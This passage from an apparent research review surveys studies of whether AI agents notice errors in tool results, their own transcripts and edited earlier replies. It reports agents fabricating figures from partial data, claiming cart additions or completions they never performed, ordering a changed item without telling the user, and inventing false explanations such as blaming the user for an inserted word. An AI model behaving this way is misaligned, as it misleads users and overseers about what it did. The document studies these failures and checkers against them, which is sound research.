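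On the tasks with many revisions, the models averaged 61% when the conversation included their own earlier replies, 75% when GPT-5.5's replies replaced them, and 75% when it included no replies. Removing the models' replies helped as much as replacing them, so their own summaries and half-finished plans had apparently led them to keep using old values. The effect was large for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from 50% with its own replies to 74% with none, and close to zero for Claude Opus 4.6.

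The results were different on the cat-hair tasks, where the averages were 44% with the model's own replies, 53% with GPT-5.5's and 41% with none. A good reply could turn a passing remark into an explicit condition, for instance by recommending only pet-safe plants, and the model could then use that condition many turns later. These averages come from one run and one judge model, so small differences mean little.

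Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a similar test on six kinds of task, including coding, mathematics and database queries. A simulated user gave each instruction in pieces over several messages. The researchers then replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller subset, the gain was 0.069 with "Acknowledged" and 0.068 with replacements as long as the original replies, so the improvement did not come from shortening the text.

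They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when given the same task in a single message. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, although most replacements changed nothing. That percentage probably overstates the harm, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and a failed conversation can succeed by luck on a second attempt. They tested this on a subset of conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, and found that replacing a reply helped more than rerunning the conversation. The user's messages also stayed fixed, whereas a real user would have responded to what the assistant said.

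An agent that deleted all its old replies would therefore lose useful reminders along with outdated values. It would do better to restate the order after each change, so that the most recent version is also the most explicit.

### A choice that nobody wrote down

A model can retain only what is in its context. If a user asks an agent to pick a dessert and keep it secret until dinner, and the agent replies "Done" without recording a dessert in its context, it has retained no choice, although it is natural to assume that it has.

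Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE". When he later asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten. In another version, he wrote the choice into the context, for example "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." The models then assigned the written choice about 99.9% of the probability among the possible answers. In a separate test that asked for the option itself rather than its number, both models recovered it in all 160 cases.

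The first result follows from the fact that the model has only the transcript to work from. After "DONE", that transcript is the same in every run of the game. A run that later produces 3 is therefore identical at that point to one that later produces 7, so neither can already contain its own secret number. The model may favour 7 from the start, but then it favours 7 in every run. It makes the choice when it answers the later question. When Shkolnikov let a model name an option and left that answer in the transcript, its later answers followed it in about 99% of cases. Because the model depends on the written record, someone who edits the transcript can also tell it that it chose something else.

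The same point casts doubt on some apparent failures of memory. Earlier researchers asked a model about its secret at several stages of a guessing game and interpreted its changing answers as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the context contained no choice of secret, and almost none when he wrote one into it. The models had not forgotten their secret, because the context had never contained one.

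The argument doesn't apply if a model names its choice in hidden reasoning and the application keeps that reasoning in the context, because the choice is then written down. But an agent that replied "Done" without naming a dessert anywhere has no record to check a confirmation against. If the shop confirms a tiramisu and the agent objects that it had picked something else, the agent is making up that earlier choice.

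### Why recall does not guarantee noticing

Models can usually state a fact from the transcript when asked for it. But a question such as "Which dish did the user order?" makes this easier by identifying the fact to look for.

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck used probes to look for a value that the user had stated three turns earlier. Just before a model wrote its query, the probes could identify the value in only 18% to 31% of cases. When the researchers supplied the name of the field, such as "food:", the figure rose to between 62% and 94%. Naming a field also showed that the models sometimes had information they had not used. When Qwen-7B had left one of the user's requirements out of a query, adding only the name of the missing field led it to fill in the right value in about 61% of cases. For Llama-8B the figure was about 19%.

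A shop's confirmation gives the agent less help than a question. It mentions the dish, which may help the agent recall the original order, but it states "beef" as fact. Without being asked, the agent has to check this by finding the user's request and comparing the two. In *MemOps*, the closest step is identifying which of the user's messages changed a fact and how. In the long setting, the seven models did this correctly for only 41% to 67% of questions, although they nearly always chose the right value when they saw the candidates side by side.

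A model can also break a rule it still has available. In one *Hy-MultiTurn* task, a user tells the assistant to quarantine batches of medicine only after certain formal signals, such as a failed laboratory result. The user later passes on some informal worries and asks for an update, adding that a manager would like quarantine actions listed for each batch. Models often listed them anyway. Scores on this kind of task stayed between 56% and 57% when the earlier replies were changed. Ye and colleagues attribute the failures to models' tendency to act too soon, not to lost information.

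Finally, a recall question asked after the event becomes part of the context for its answer. As Shkolnikov argues about secret choices, the answer reflects the model's state after the question, which may differ from its state before. Yes-no tests of how a model understands a conversation have the same limit. An agent that relays the shop's confirmation of the beef lasagne without comment, and later correctly recalls the vegetarian order, may never have compared the two.

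## Noticing that a tool returned the wrong thing

An agent that still has the vegetarian order can catch the shop's mistake only by comparing the order with the confirmation. Several studies test whether agents make such comparisons when a tool returns something wrong.

### A broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), together with the output of a broken calculator. They corrupted each answer by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. Accuracy was up to 47% lower than when the models had no calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong answer and make up a justification for it.

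A short warning that the tool could be wrong greatly helped some models. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%. Most of GPT-3.5's errors had therefore come from trusting the calculator rather than from weak arithmetic.

The researchers also showed the models 300 wrong and 300 right calculator answers and asked them only to accept or reject each one. GPT-4 judged 91% to 97% of the answers correctly, depending on the prompt, while Command-R, a weaker model, judged 59% to 80% correctly. With a warning, the weaker models also rejected many correct answers, so part of the warning's effect was to make them more likely to reject any answer, right or wrong.

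Models were more likely to reject an answer that looked different from the correct one as text, even if the numerical error was small. They missed far more errors in answers above a million. The larger models could spot most errors even in problems they couldn't solve themselves. This is encouraging, since an agent often calls a tool because it doesn't know the answer.

All five models are long out of date. The test was also easier than an agent's usual work, because each model had only one result to look at and, in the accept-or-reject version, was told to look for an error.

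### Error messages and wrong values

Obada Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (October 2026) tests agents in the middle of longer tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. It includes 1,920 trials across 24 tasks, which have a median of five user messages each. It tests three pairs of models. Each pair has a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, and an ordinary model from the same family. The pairs are Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two versions of Qwen3.

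Each trial contained at most one planted error, and the tools worked normally afterwards. Three kinds of error came with an error message: the tool timed out, it was no longer available, or it rejected the request because one of its parameters had a new name. In the silent kind, the tool returned a value of the right type with the wrong content. For example, the software changed a number by 20% to 60% or dropped an item from a list.

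| What the tool returned | Trials analysed | Agent treated it as a problem | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout message | 379 | 91.6% | 2.00 |
| Message that the tool is unavailable | 273 | 91.2% | 1.97 |
| Message rejecting a parameter | 284 | 91.2% | 1.97 |
| All explicit failures | 936 | 91.3% | 1.98 |
| Wrong value, no message | 374 | 58.8% | 0.84 |
| Sound result | 306 | 26.8% | – |

The last column gives the sensitivity *d′*, calculated from each detection rate and the 26.8% rate for sound results:

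*d′* (explicit) = *z*(0.913) − *z*(0.268) = 1.36 + 0.62 ≈ 1.98

*d′* (silent) = *z*(0.588) − *z*(0.268) = 0.22 + 0.62 ≈ 0.84

Under the bell-curve assumption, an agent shown a faulty result and a sound one side by side would pick out the faulty one about 92% of the time if it came with an error message, and about 72% of the time if it didn't. The three explicit failures call for different responses (trying again, finding another tool and rewriting the request), but agents detected them at almost the same rate, which suggests that they react mainly to the error message.

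The 26.8% is an imperfect measure of the false-alarm rate, because even a successful call can return bad news and an agent may still be commenting on an earlier difficulty. The judge also looked at a call halfway through the clean trials, whereas the wrong values typically arrived at the second call. If the true false-alarm rate were 10%, *d′* would be 1.50 for silent failures and 2.64 for explicit ones. The gap would still be 1.14, because both use the same baseline. The comparison between explicit and silent failures is therefore more reliable than either value of *d′*.

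The study's estimates are also quite uncertain because it has only 24 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of wrong values runs from 45.7% to 71.2%.

Agents let through 41% of the wrong values, but they probably had no way to notice some of these. Kraishan gives the example of a fuel level higher than the tank's capacity, which an agent can recognise as impossible. But if the tool reports 30 litres instead of 40 and the transcript contains no other reading, the agent has nothing to check the figure against.

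In the hardest set of cases in *ToolRobustBench* (2026), the software removes information from a tool's output. A person checked 60 of these cases and judged that the right answer was fully or partly recoverable from the remaining output in 68.3% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model on this set, succeeded in 27.8% of all 144 cases. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because "partly recoverable" is a lenient standard, but they suggest that models miss many answers that a person could work out.

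Wrong values had little effect on the final state in Kraishan's trials. Runs with wrong values ended in the same state as a clean run 60.4% of the time, while two clean runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. But the software had changed only what the tool reported, not the underlying data. An agent that passes on a wrong fuel level misinforms the user but changes nothing in the car, so a check of the final state would not detect the error.

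It is also unclear how much noticing helped. For the same kind of fault, agents that treated the result as a problem had about 1.5 times the odds of recovering as agents that didn't. When Kraishan also accounted for which model was running, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Half of the revenue

In a November 2026 study, Kaynar and colleagues examined agents' final answers to the user. They gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and caused nine kinds of fault in 2,100 runs. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values as fact, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

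| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but it fabricated more than three times as often and was much less likely to report its failures.

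The kind of fault also mattered. When the system denied access to a file, agents fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. When a tool returned only part of the data, they fabricated in 38.3% of runs, and even DeepSeek-V4 did so in 27.2%. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault determines the outcome more than the model does, but in their analysis the kind of fault explains only about 6% of the variance in fabrication and the model about 4%. Most of the variance therefore comes from something else, such as the task or chance.

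In one run, a tool returned half of the rows in a table of sales. The agent added them up and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750:

$32,000 (rows returned) + $16,750 (rows missing) = $48,750

The agent's arithmetic and every figure in the rows it received were correct, but it wrongly described those rows as the complete set. Doubling the partial total would also have given a wrong answer, $64,000, because the missing half of the rows held about 34% of the revenue. The agent needed to get the missing rows or say that the total was incomplete.

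"Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since the agent didn't invent a number. The example also differs from the beef lasagne one, where the order and the confirmation are both in the context. A list of sales that stops halfway can look exactly like a shorter complete list, so the agent may have to look for evidence of the error. With a database, it could query the table's row count, because this kind of fault can't cut short a single-row result.

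Kaynar and colleagues argue that agents accept bad data when they first see it and then base their answers on it. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or garbled data (91%), the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. This is fairly weak evidence, because an agent that noticed the problem might have tried another tool or reported it instead of repeating the call.

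They also found that agents which retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried it once or not at all. This counts against the idea that repeated failures lead agents to invent answers. But a truncated result doesn't count as a visible failure, so all the runs with truncated data fall into the group with few retries and raise its fabrication rate. When the system denied access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

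A separate experiment provides better evidence because it changed only what the tool returned, keeping the task, the tool and the moment of the fault the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when they received a message that the data was unavailable. The difference between partial data and the unavailable message was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% versus 0%) and small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% versus 33%). Plausible but incomplete data therefore causes fabrication, at least in most of these models.

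The reported fabrication rate for partial data is probably too low, because the fault changed the data in only 223 of the 324 runs. If every fabrication occurred in those 223 runs, the rate among agents that actually received incomplete data was about 56%.

### Does reasoning help?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. Kraishan found that reasoning models treated a fault as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary models in the same families. When Kaynar and colleagues had their agents work without writing out any reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

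| | Kraishan | Kaynar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Reasoning models with ordinary models of the same family | The same agents with and without written reasoning |
| Measure | Whether the agent's next message treats the result as a problem | Whether the final answer states wrong or unsupported values |
| Effect of reasoning | Noticing 9.3 points lower | Fabrication 8.3 points lower |
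| Effect on success | No clear difference in recovery | No difference in correct answers |

Both findings can be true. Kraishan told all the models to work step by step, so the ordinary ones could also reason in writing between tool calls. He therefore compared some reasoning with more of it, while Kaynar and colleagues compared some reasoning with none. A few written sentences may be enough for an agent to point out that a list looks short, and longer reasoning may add little.

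The measures differ too. In Kraishan's study, a reasoning model that spotted the problem in its private thinking and tried something else without mentioning it would count as not having noticed. This may have happened, since the reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often than the ordinary ones. Kraishan suggests instead that the extra thinking helps a model find alternatives more than it helps it check results. Researchers would have to score the private reasoning as well as the messages to decide between the two explanations.

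The evidence against reasoning models is also uneven. The drop in noticing was 16.6 points for Qwen3, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek difference could be due to chance, and the Claude difference disappeared in one of the two analyses. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

The studies agree that reasoning didn't change how often agents succeeded. Without written reasoning, Kaynar's agents answered correctly in 45.5% of runs, almost the same share as with it, but honest failures fell from 37.1% to about 29%. Reasoning had mainly made agents more likely to admit that they lacked the data instead of giving a wrong answer.

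### Reminders and outside checks

Kraishan prompted the two Claude models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what they expected, but this made almost no difference. Across all faults, detection rose by 0.6 points for the ordinary model and 2.5 points for the reasoning model, both within the range of chance. Detection of wrong values fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

This contrasts with the calculator experiment, where a warning helped a lot. Kraishan attributes the difference to the earlier models having one output to judge, while his agents had to notice the anomaly in the middle of a task. The wording may also matter, since Sun and colleagues told the models that the tool was sometimes wrong, whereas Kraishan's instruction gave no reason for suspicion. Even in the calculator experiment, GPT-4, the stronger model, gained little from the warning. Kraishan tried only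 one instruction on two closely related models, so other wordings might still work.

Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to give a value that hadn't come from a tool. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, and when the system denied access to a file, it fell from 15% to 6%. With partial data, the fabrication rate was 38% before the instruction and 40% after. The agent that added up half the sales had already obeyed the instruction, because its figures came from a tool.

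A separate checker worked better. While the agent works, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step after an error has appeared and can send the agent a correction. When the agent submits its answer, ordinary code looks for the answer's main figures in the tool results and recalculates sums and averages from the retrieved rows. A language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the question. If the answer fails any of these tests, the agent can revise it once.

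The checker cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. An earlier version, which only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, was poor at choosing which answers to reject. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The improved checker made 6.4 extra model calls per run on average. With it, Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its share of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points.

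With partial data, the checker lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and a version without the language-model check of the final answer didn't lower it at all. In the sales example, the code approves the answer because the rows the agent received add up to $32,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't intervene either, because it acts only after an error and a shortened list doesn't produce one. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. To catch this mistake, a checker would need information from outside the result, such as the number of rows in the full table.

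### Wrong carts and missing orders

In online shopping tests, the error is a mismatch between what the user asked for and what the agent has put in the cart. Test designers don't usually plant these errors, and the agent may have caused them itself.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks on live websites, using software that blocked the final request so that nothing was actually bought. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. One task was to order a Big Mac and 20 McNuggets on DoorDash with the fastest delivery. Claude put a Big Mac and a box of 20 McNuggets in the cart, said "Both items are correct" and went to the checkout. It never finished choosing the delivery option, and the recorded request could not have placed an order because it lacked the cart's identifier.

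Zhang and colleagues call this a false completion, but the remark they quote was about the cart and matched the task as printed. Their judge objected to the single box of 20 because the person who did the task for comparison ordered two boxes of ten. The software would have blocked a valid order too, so the agent could never have received a confirmation to check. The case does show that a correct cart and a confident remark are not evidence that an order was placed.

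*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tested eight fairly small agents that served a simulated customer in a shop with 10,000 products. The final cart contained exactly the right items and quantities in 30% to 57% of shopping trials, depending on the agent. On average, 5.0% to 15.8% of the actions an agent said it had taken had no matching tool call.

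In one conversation, the customer asked for a cap and a woollen hat. The agent replied that it had added both, but it had not called the tool that adds items, and the customer answered that the cart hadn't changed. The transcript showed the missing call, so the agent could have noticed before it replied. In another, the agent found everything the customer wanted but left 28 different products in the cart instead of 15, including nine units of an item when the customer wanted one. The agents had a tool for viewing the cart, but these trials can't show which step failed, because an agent with the wrong cart may have forgotten the request, searched badly or never checked.

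*CARE* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, describes a customer who had paid for desserts and asked why the order was unconfirmed. The agent's lookup tool returned an older order from a different shop, and the agent reported on that one. The agent correctly described the mix-up only after the customer objected, and it then ran the same lookup and showed the customer the same wrong order again. The conversation ended with a transfer to a human.

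Some agents do report a mismatch. In a negotiation experiment in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent accepted a deal that gave its user two hats and a ball. The system then asked it to confirm a deal with only the two hats. The agent told the user that the terms had changed and asked which deal to confirm. This is very close to the lasagne order, except that the agent had a reason to read the terms, because its task at that point was to ask for approval of the deal. An agent that gets a routine confirmation after placing an order has no such reason. Agents can also notice a mismatch and not report it. In *iPrefBench* (2026), one noticed that a shop had selected another colour of tumbler but ordered it without mentioning the change.

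### Silent failures in working tools

Experiments with planted errors don't measure how often real tools fail in this way. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 scientific databases that agents can use through ToolUniverse, a collection of research tools, and confirmed silent failures in 91 of 198 test cases (46%). The researchers built each test case around a failure they already suspected from documentation and user reports, so 46% is not the rate at which the tools fail in ordinary use.

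Most of the failures arose before the data reached the agent. The researchers traced 52 to the databases' programming interfaces and 25 to the wrappers, the code that connects those interfaces to the agent. For instance, a search of a database with more than 61,000 biological structures returned at most 1,000 records. The wrapper for a microbial genome database left out each genome's quality figures, although the database had supplied them.

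An agent might find a result of exactly 1,000 records suspicious. It is much less likely to notice that a quality figure has been left out, unless it knows the database well. The practical fix for many of these failures is therefore to repair the wrapper or make its output list what it leaves out. The agent in the audit ran on a small Gemini model. It generally told the user about explicit failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't disclose silent ones. Singh and colleagues don't give a count.

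### Newer models

The detection and fabrication rates in these two studies may not hold for current flagship models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which neither study tested. Kraishan's six models are all at least a year old. Of the four agents Kaynar and colleagues tested, only DeepSeek-V4 is from 2026, and they used Claude Opus 5.5 only to grade the answers.

A few results cover more recent systems. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) tests DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Max, and MiniMax M3 on 80 tasks with silent failures. The tasks come from *When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent can often reach its goal by another route. The main measure is whether the agent completes the whole task, which doesn't show whether it noticed the fault.

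*Anchor* (2026) describes one run in which GPT-5.5 was entering a sales order in a web form. The model remarked that a blank line had appeared where the product should be and that the selection didn't seem to have worked, but it carried on without checking that the form had saved the customer, product and quantity. One run can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a fairly recent model can notice a fault and fail to follow it up.

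Newer models may still have this problem. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), three frontier models without a safeguard gave wrong answers in 70.2% of tasks with silent faults, close to the 74.0% for seven open models.

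## Noticing that its own earlier words were changed

An agent that checks a shop's confirmation against its own record of the order can miss an error in the confirmation if someone has edited the record to match. Psychologists studied a similar situation in people long before anyone tested it in models.

### Choice blindness in people

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected at once in only 46 of 354 such trials (13%). Even when the researchers counted everything participants said afterwards, the detection rate was no more than 26%.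 The researchers called this effect "choice blindness".

Most participants gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and these were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. Some participants certainly invented their reasons, because they mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the woman's smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. These participants still had some memory of the face they had picked, but they didn't object to the swap.

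Researchers disagree about whether the participants failed to notice. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed but were simply afraid to speak up. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues repeated the experiment on a computer with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participants reported them. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often detect the swap but hesitate to mention it.

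They call this evidence conclusive, which is too strong. In their first experiment, only 11 participants had usable data for swaps they reported neither at the time nor later. A wider pupil also doesn't show that a person knew what had happened, only that they reacted to the picture. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat silence as a failure to notice.

People also report more when asked. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), 12 of 32 participants objected to at least one swap at the time, and another 12 mentioned the swaps when researchers later asked whether there had been any problems. Nobody wrongly reported a swap when shown the face they had chosen. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018), participants detected 18.9% of swaps immediately and 60.9% at some point.

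Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with text instead of faces. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of chatbot replies, a task that AI companies use to collect training data. Each person judged 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, Wu presented the rejected reply on the next page as the one the person had selected and asked them to justify the choice. Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%).

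One participant had picked a reply that explained why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The next page showed a different reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Across all 200 swaps, 21% of the justifications fitted the substituted reply and 34.5% fitted the original. Another 35.5% were too vague to assign, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models did most of the sorting, so the percentages are approximate, but they suggest that many participants remembered something of their original choice and still didn't object to the swap.

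The participants also had little information to work with, because they could no longer see the other reply and the page didn't show which one they had picked. Many of the choices may have been close, since the participants agreed with the existing ratings of the same pairs only 56.1% of the time. A language model in the same situation usually has its earlier answer in the context.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

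Wu gave 200 of these pairs to each of 15 models. A model picked a reply, say B, and explained why. The next message congratulated it on preferring A and asked what made A stronger. This claim about the model's choice was false, and the model's actual answer was still in the context, unaltered. Wu varied the user's message and the earlier answer to separate several possible influences.

| Condition | What the user's message does | What the comparison isolates | Result |
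|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Names the model's real choice | The effect of asking again | Baseline |
| Calm false claim | Names the other reply | The effect of the false claim | Nine models accepted it in at most 1.5% of trials, and six in 4.1% to 33.0% |
| Calm false claim, no written reasons | Names the other reply, when the model's earlier answer was only a letter | The effect of the model's own reasons | Acceptance rose significantly in four models and stayed near zero in six; one model showed the opposite pattern |
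| Open pressure | Names the real choice, but calls the other reply much better and asks the model to reconsider | The effect of disagreement | Median acceptance of 91.4% in 13 models |

Removing the reasons had the largest effect on DeepSeek-R1, which went from accepting 1.5% of the false claims to accepting 51.7%. This is weak evidence for Wu's inference that detection relies on "shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring". Even without the reasons, the transcript still shows that the model chose B and the user says A, so very shallow text matching, comparing the two letters, would be enough to expose the false claim. DeepSeek-R1 either failed to use this information or went along with the user anyway.

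The six models that stayed near zero are also hard to reconcile with the claim. Wu suggests that they re-read the two original replies. But a model could learn only which reply it would prefer now by re-reading them, and it would still have to look at the letter to find out which one it had chosen.

It is also unclear what genuine self-monitoring would be in a system whose only record of the conversation is the transcript. Shkolnikov's experiments with secret choices showed that a model has no hidden memory of a choice. An agent that compares the user's claim with its own earlier answer is making the same kind of check it should make between an order and a confirmation. Some models do this much less reliably when the record is short, which is the more useful finding.

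Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of noticing. A model asked to explain what makes A stronger may take the request as an instruction to argue for A, and could follow it while still having access to its real choice. Models were more likely to accept the false claim when their original preference was weak, which fits this explanation and a failure to notice equally well. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 objected to the false claim in 99 of 100 conversations. In the other conversation, it had called reply A unhelpful and repetitive, but after the false claim it described A as focused and clear.

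In the test under pressure, the user correctly names the model's choice, so there is no error to notice. The result shows instead that models readily give up a preference when a user disagrees, which may be reasonable for a question of taste, such as which of two chatbot replies is better. Wu can't say how often models would accept a false claim made under pressure. A coding mistake gave two models that combination, and he excluded their results.

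### A word replaced as the model writes

A model can correct a false claim by reading its earlier answer, but this doesn't help if someone has changed the answer. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) makes such changes while the model is still writing. Whenever the model writes "the", the software replaces it with another word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continues from the altered text.

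Cetoli tested 19 models with public weights, from about 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 100 simple factual questions with each of 101 replacements, for 10,100 trials per model. Three of the tested models judged all the replies by majority vote, deciding separately whether each reply remarked on the odd word, gave the right answer, became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, and stated that a word had been substituted.

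Models remarked on the odd word in 1% to 46% of replies, depending on the model. Between 12% and 48% of the replies still contained the right answer. The most common reaction, in 62% to 97% of replies, was to lose track of the conversation. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted, and no model did so in more than 1.3% of its replies.

When the models did comment, they usually gave a false explanation. When "doormat" appeared in Qwen2.5-14B's answer about the number of letters in the English alphabet, the model suggested that the user had made a typo. Qwen2.5-72B apologised for the word "Rowboat", which followed a sentence about the days of the week, and claimed that it had meant to write "That's all!". Gemma 3 27B answered its question correctly, then explained a stray "scarf" as an attempt to be playful.

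These explanations resemble the reasons people gave for choosing the wrong face, but they may have a simpler cause. The odd word appears in the model's own reply, and nothing in the visible text shows that software put it there. Typos and slips are much more common than secret substitutions, so a typo is a sensible guess. But the model is wrong to present the guess as fact and to blame the user for a word the user never wrote. An agent that explains a wrong order this way could send its user looking for the mistake in the wrong place.

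The models had some evidence of each swap, because their internal computations just before it had favoured "the", and later computations can draw on earlier ones. On average, their predictions also became less certain after a swap, even in models that rarely mentioned it.

The benchmark probably makes the substitution unnecessarily hard to report, because the software also alters the model's attempts to explain it. Qwen2.5-32B wrote, "Lantern is replaced with lantern, which is not a word," which may well have been an attempt to name the word "the". The repeated swaps also fill the reply with nonsense, making it hard for a model to write coherently. A single substitution in an otherwise normal reply would be a fairer test of whether a model can name the cause.

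Cetoli also tried "Mandela effect", a term for a false memory that many people share, as a replacement. This hint raised the share of replies that remarked on the odd text from 16% to 22%, but also raised the share that lost track of the conversation from 78% to 89%.

In two model families where Cetoli tested several generations of similar size, the later models remarked on the odd word less often.

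| Model, from older to newer within each family | Remarked on the odd word | Gave the right answer | Lost the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33% | 43% | 75% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 44% | 64% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 5% | 17% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9% | 47% | 66% |

The reason is unclear. Some models ran in a compressed form that may have changed their behaviour, and the standard settings may have left newer models' reasoning modes off. Gemma 4 31B often gave the right answer without comment, which may be what its developers want when a user asks a simple question. In one trial it wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra", then corrected itself to "Canberra" without mentioning the error.

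### Replies that the model did not write

An edited order would be harder to notice than a stray "scarf" because it would be a fluent sentence that the model could have written. Wang and colleagues tested this case in their June 2026 study of inserted text.

The researchers used harmless questions of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions that the model always answered the same way. Then they inserted text that argued for the opposite answer. They chose harmless topics because a model might reject harmful text for being harmful without recognising that someone else wrote it.

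The inserted text took three forms:

- a piece of reasoning that broke off in mid-sentence, which the model had to continue before answering
- the first 25 or so words of the answer, which the model had to complete
- a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final answer

Finally, the researchers asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

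Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged text it had written itself, and its detection rate for insertions depended on their form. The rate was highest for inserted reasoning, at 35% (a balanced accuracy of about 0.68), and lowest for complete earlier replies, at 9%. Complete replies are the form closest to an edited order in an agent's transcript.

The yes-or-no question seems to underestimate what the model can do. With the most helpful prompting the researchers tried, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. Letting models reason before they answered, or describing in detail how the text might have been inserted, also improved balanced accuracy. That measure accounts for false alarms, so these prompts did more than make the models report insertions more often.

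In a separate test with 2,772 items, Wang and colleagues replaced assistant replies in existing conversations and tested whether 14 models noticed. When asked directly, several models could tell the replaced replies from the originals well above chance. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. When simply asked to continue the conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever denied writing a replaced reply, and they did so very rarely.

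In one of these rare cases, the inserted reply had the assistant boast about its part in identity theft and other fraud. Claude Opus 4.5 refused to continue and wrote that the earlier replies were "not things I would actually say". An edited lasagne order contains nothing so out of character for a model to object to.

### What the models go by

Style is one of the main cues models use to notice that their earlier words were changed. When Wang and colleagues had a different model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, even though the argument was the same. Changing one word of an order barely changes the style, so detection based on style would probably miss it.

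Models also rely on less sensible cues when judging whether they wrote a text. The researchers showed models long transcripts of coding tasks and asked whether they had written the assistant's part. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim a transcript if the task had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to nearly all the coding transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. Removing the hidden formatting tags from some transcripts also substantially changed how often models claimed the text.

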